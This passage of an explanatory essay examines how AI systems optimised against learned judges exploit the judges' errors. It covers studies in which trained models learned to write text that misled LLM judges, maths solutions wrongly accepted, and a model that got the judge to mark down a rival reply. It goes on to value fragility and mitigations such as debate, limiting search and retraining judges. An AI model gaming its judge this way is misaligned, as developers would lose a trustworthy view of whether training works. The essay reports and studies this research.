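Judges that reasoned did not solve the problem, although gpt-oss-120b also gave high scores to the models trained against them. The model that Liu and colleagues inspected had learned to write text that misled the judges instead of doing what users asked, and it did so in all of the more than 100 replies they checked. This model, a version of Llama with only 8 billion parameters, also did well on a public benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as its judge, scoring 89.6 per cent on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 with 85.2 per cent. The researchers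 rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b several times, but could not stop the trick. Newer judges may well catch it, but a developer who looked only at the scores would have thought that training was going well.

Errors that a judge missed are easier to identify in mathematics. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school maths problems, using judges that were given each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for a half-billion-parameter model on problems outside its training set.

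| Judge | Solutions the judge accepted, before and after | Correct solutions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Better judges wrongly accepted fewer solutions, but even with the best one, the number accepted rose while the number correct did not. In one case a larger model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger model's accuracy improved by about 5 percentage points, so the judges had caused its lack of progress. The smaller model did not detectably improve even then, so the judge may not be why the 33 per cent in the last row did not change.

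These experiments all used fairly small models and had some independent standard to check the judge against. A developer who optimised a model for moral approval would have no such standard and would see only the acceptance rate rise.

### A future that lacks only novelty

A judge that ignored just one thing people care about could do well on most test questions. According to the fragility-of-value thesis, a powerful system that optimised for such a judge might still bring about a future worth very little. A 2009 essay by Yudkowsky illustrates this with a mind that has every human value except a liking for novelty. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the result as the same "best" day repeated for ever.

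Suppose a perfect day is worth 1 the first time, and each repetition is worth half as much as the one before. A million of these days are worth 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, or just under 2 in total. A judge that ignores novelty rates them at 1,000,000. It rates a million different days worth 0.9 each at only 900,000, so the planner chooses the repetition. The judge's ratings match people's for any new day, so testing it on one day at a time would not reveal the problem.

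Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this future, because they think engineers who could give a machine every value but one could almost certainly stop it before they had finished. They also accept that nobody would have to list every value, since a machine could in principle have the goal of doing what people mean, though they consider this far beyond current methods. They argue that a system that behaves well 95 per cent of the time isn't necessarily 95 per cent good.

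Leaving a value out of an objective does more harm when that value competes with the others for resources. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied a model in which every improvement uses up limited resources, so an optimiser takes resources away from anything its objective leaves out. One reader thought this result followed too easily from the assumption, since some changes improve several things at once. A vaccine programme, for example, can save both lives and money. The argument is more convincing for a system that has already made all the easy improvements of this kind.

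Critics of the thesis point to human faces. Faces are complicated, and nobody has written down everything that makes one look right, but programs trained on photographs generate convincing faces without leaving out features such as the nose. Perhaps a system that learns about values from examples will not leave out anything important either.

Soares replied with a point about the most face-like image, which one reader explained using a common design for programs that draw faces. One network, the generator, draws faces, and another, the discriminator, is trained to tell them from real photographs. The generator draws faces like those in the photographs. The reader said that an image chosen to get the highest possible score from the discriminator would probably not look human, but hadn't tried it. This is a problem of adversarial robustness, meaning how well a judge withstands inputs designed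 to fool it. Gao and colleagues note that researchers have found such inputs for all kinds of neural networks.

A defender of the comparison answered that it was only about whether learning leaves out key features. The defender also doubted that alignment requires a judge that can withstand an arbitrarily clever opponent.

The two sides are describing different uses of a model. If a hospital asks a model for the sort of plan a good administrator would write, it is using the model like the generator, and the example of faces is a good reason to expect a sensible plan. If it instead has a system search millions of plans for the one the model rates highest, it is using the model like the discriminator. The second use could be much less safe, even if the model has the same knowledge of hospitals in both cases.

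### Extending concepts to new cases

Even a planner that searches very little will meet unfamiliar cases if the world changes. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that philosophy is partly a way of deciding how to apply concepts to cases unlike those we learned them from. He wants AI systems to extend human concepts as people would on reflection.

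One of his examples is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People could start from the same moral practices, extend them in different ways and reach different answers, perhaps none of them objectively correct. They might still care a great deal that a system extended moral concepts in their way, even if they could not fully describe that way. Teaching a system to do this could be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

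Carlsmith is most worried about manipulation. People agree that brainwashing is manipulative but are less sure about emotional rhetoric. A system that could predict exactly how someone would react to each possible sentence would constantly face unclear cases. It often couldn't ask people what to do, because the situation might be too complicated to explain or there might be no time. And because the wording could change the answer, choosing how to ask could itself be manipulative.

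He doesn't think a system has to get every such question right. People constantly make philosophical mistakes without ruining the future, and it takes no subtle philosophy to recognise that a machine shouldn't kill everyone. Borderline cases may also matter less. Someone who values life needn't worry much about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive. A system with a slightly different concept of honesty could still be honest enough in the cases that matter.

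Carlsmith expects very capable systems to know how people would extend their concepts, and thinks it will be harder to make the systems reason that way. This is again the difference between representing a value and pursuing it. But for a model that serves only as a judge, whether it knows how people would extend their concepts is also a serious question, because developers are already using such judges.

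### What would count as evidence

A model may fail to notice that a case is new. *Value generalisation 2* argues that a system must recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, work out which concepts matter in it and then weigh them. On this view, language models are already good at the weighing but often accept the description they are given. The post's example adapts a story in which Plato defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken in response. The post's author told Claude 5 Fable that Diogenes was gripping a small, pale fellow by the neck and arguing that the fellow was too stupid to be human. The model did not realise that the fellow was the plucked chicken. It replied that he was clearly human and suggested that Diogenes use a chicken instead.

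This result is weak evidence. A commenter pointed out that spectators would have seen the chicken, whereas the model had only a few words. A person given the same words would probably have made the same mistake, as the post partly acknowledges. A fairer test would compare how often the model and people ask for more details when a description seems incomplete.

It is harder to test whether a model's final verdict is the one people would reach on reflection, because nobody has the correct answers. Soares proposed a test that uses a model trained only on old text, which could be adapted to moral questions that arose later, such as whether to allow a new fertility treatment. However, later opinion might not be wiser than earlier opinion.

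Researchers could instead observe how people's judgements change as they reflect. They could give 200 unfamiliar cases to panels of people, record their first verdicts, and record their verdicts again after the panels had studied the facts and arguments for a month. If the panels changed their minds about 60 cases, a model that predicted only the first verdicts would still match 70 per cent of the final verdicts. The researchers should therefore check whether the model predicted those 60 changes without also predicting many that never happened. They should also give each case to two separate panels. If the two panels agreed on only 80 per cent of cases after a month, this kind of reflection would leave many cases unsettled, and a model that matched one panel on every case would differ from the other on a fifth of them.

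Such a test covers only what the panels can understand. Researchers could go slightly further by asking a model to decide a technical matter on behalf of people who can't follow it, then teaching those people the subject and seeing whether they approve of the decision. If the model did the teaching, their approval would be much weaker evidence. Carlsmith also suggests letting AI systems reflect on and revise their own principles in a contained setting, to see which principles they end up with. This would show how a system reasons, but people would still have to judge whether they liked the result.

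### Limiting the search

Developers can reduce the harm from a weak judge's errors by optimising less strongly against its scores. In the example with normal errors, taking the best of 10 plans instead of the best of 1,000 gives up about half of the expected value. That loss may be acceptable if the larger search might reach the judge's worst mistakes. Marklund and colleagues prove that constraining a system's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

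This assumes that developers know how much to optimise, which depends on errors they have not found. The usual penalty on KL divergence doesn't solve this problem. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had much the same effect as stopping the training early, and the model did no better at any given distance from its starting point. Limiting optimisation also has a commercial cost, so a competitor may decide not to do it.

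*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* is more hopeful, arguing that a concept has to withstand only the pressure that a system puts on it. A system that avoids lying while doing its work puts less pressure on the concept of honesty than one that tries to be as honest as possible. But *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the previous essay in Carlsmith's series, concedes that a system with long-term goals may look for the nearest plan that its rules don't forbid. For example, a system that is forbidden to lie could still mislead people with carefully chosen truths.

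### Asking when uncertain

A judge could also report how uncertain it is, and the planner could leave the plans it is unsure about to people. This would work well if the judge were always unsure when it was wrong, but a search for plans with high, confident ratings will also find cases where the judge is confidently wrong.

Suppose the judge with heavy-tailed errors flags 99 per cent of its large errors, and the planner discards the flagged plans. Among 1,000 plans, there is about a two-thirds chance that no unflagged error is larger than 5. Among a million plans, the largest unflagged error will typically be about 120. The planner will still choose an ordinary plan that the judge greatly overrates, so a warning system that is good enough for a small search can fail in a large one.

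People must also be able to answer the questions they are asked. They can often answer when a judge is unsure about a family's budget, but they may not understand the question in Carlsmith's cases of manipulation. Where most people make the same mistake, asking more people won't help.

### Debate between models

In a debate, one model defends a plan, another attacks it, and a person or a third model decides who is right. Proponents hope that pointing out a flaw is easier than hiding it. In the problem about the three children's pictures, the attacking model would only have to write "5 + 8 + 28 = 41" for the judge to see the mistake.

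For debate to work, the judge must be able to check the decisive point, and the opponent must try to find it. Two copies of one model might overlook the same flaw, or both might do better by flattering the judge. When Liu and colleagues used judges that compared two replies, the trained model learned to make the judge mark down the other reply unfairly. This was not a debate, because the other side could not respond, but it suggests that rewarding debaters for winning could teach them to do the same. Debate seems least helpful when the dispute is about how to extend a concept to new cases. For example, no single step in the argument can settle whether a persuasive speech was manipulative.

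### Retraining the judge

Developers can also collect new human judgements on the system's current outputs and retrain the judge on them. The design that generates faces does something similar, because its discriminator keeps learning as the generator improves. One commenter predicted that the faces would start to look strange if developers stopped training the discriminator but kept training the generator.

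Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning. If developers divide the same total distance, d, into k rounds and retrain the judge for each, the final score rises by

β × d × ln k

Using ten rounds instead of one adds 2.3 × β × d, and adding the same amount again takes a hundred rounds in total. The estimate assumes that each new judge is as good as the last one was at the start of its round, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail if the rounds become too short. Retraining repairs errors that appear as replies move away from the judge's examples, but it does not remove the loss from random error, which was half of the rating in the example with normal errors.

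Fresh labels help only if the people who supply them can see what went wrong. They would notice a reply that ignores the user's request, but might approve a plan that would cause harm ten years later. Retraining also takes time, so the system must not do anything irreversible before the new judge is ready. This condition is realistic for a chatbot that has begun to write overlong answers, but much less so for a system that runs a power grid, where a blackout might be the first sign of a bad judge.
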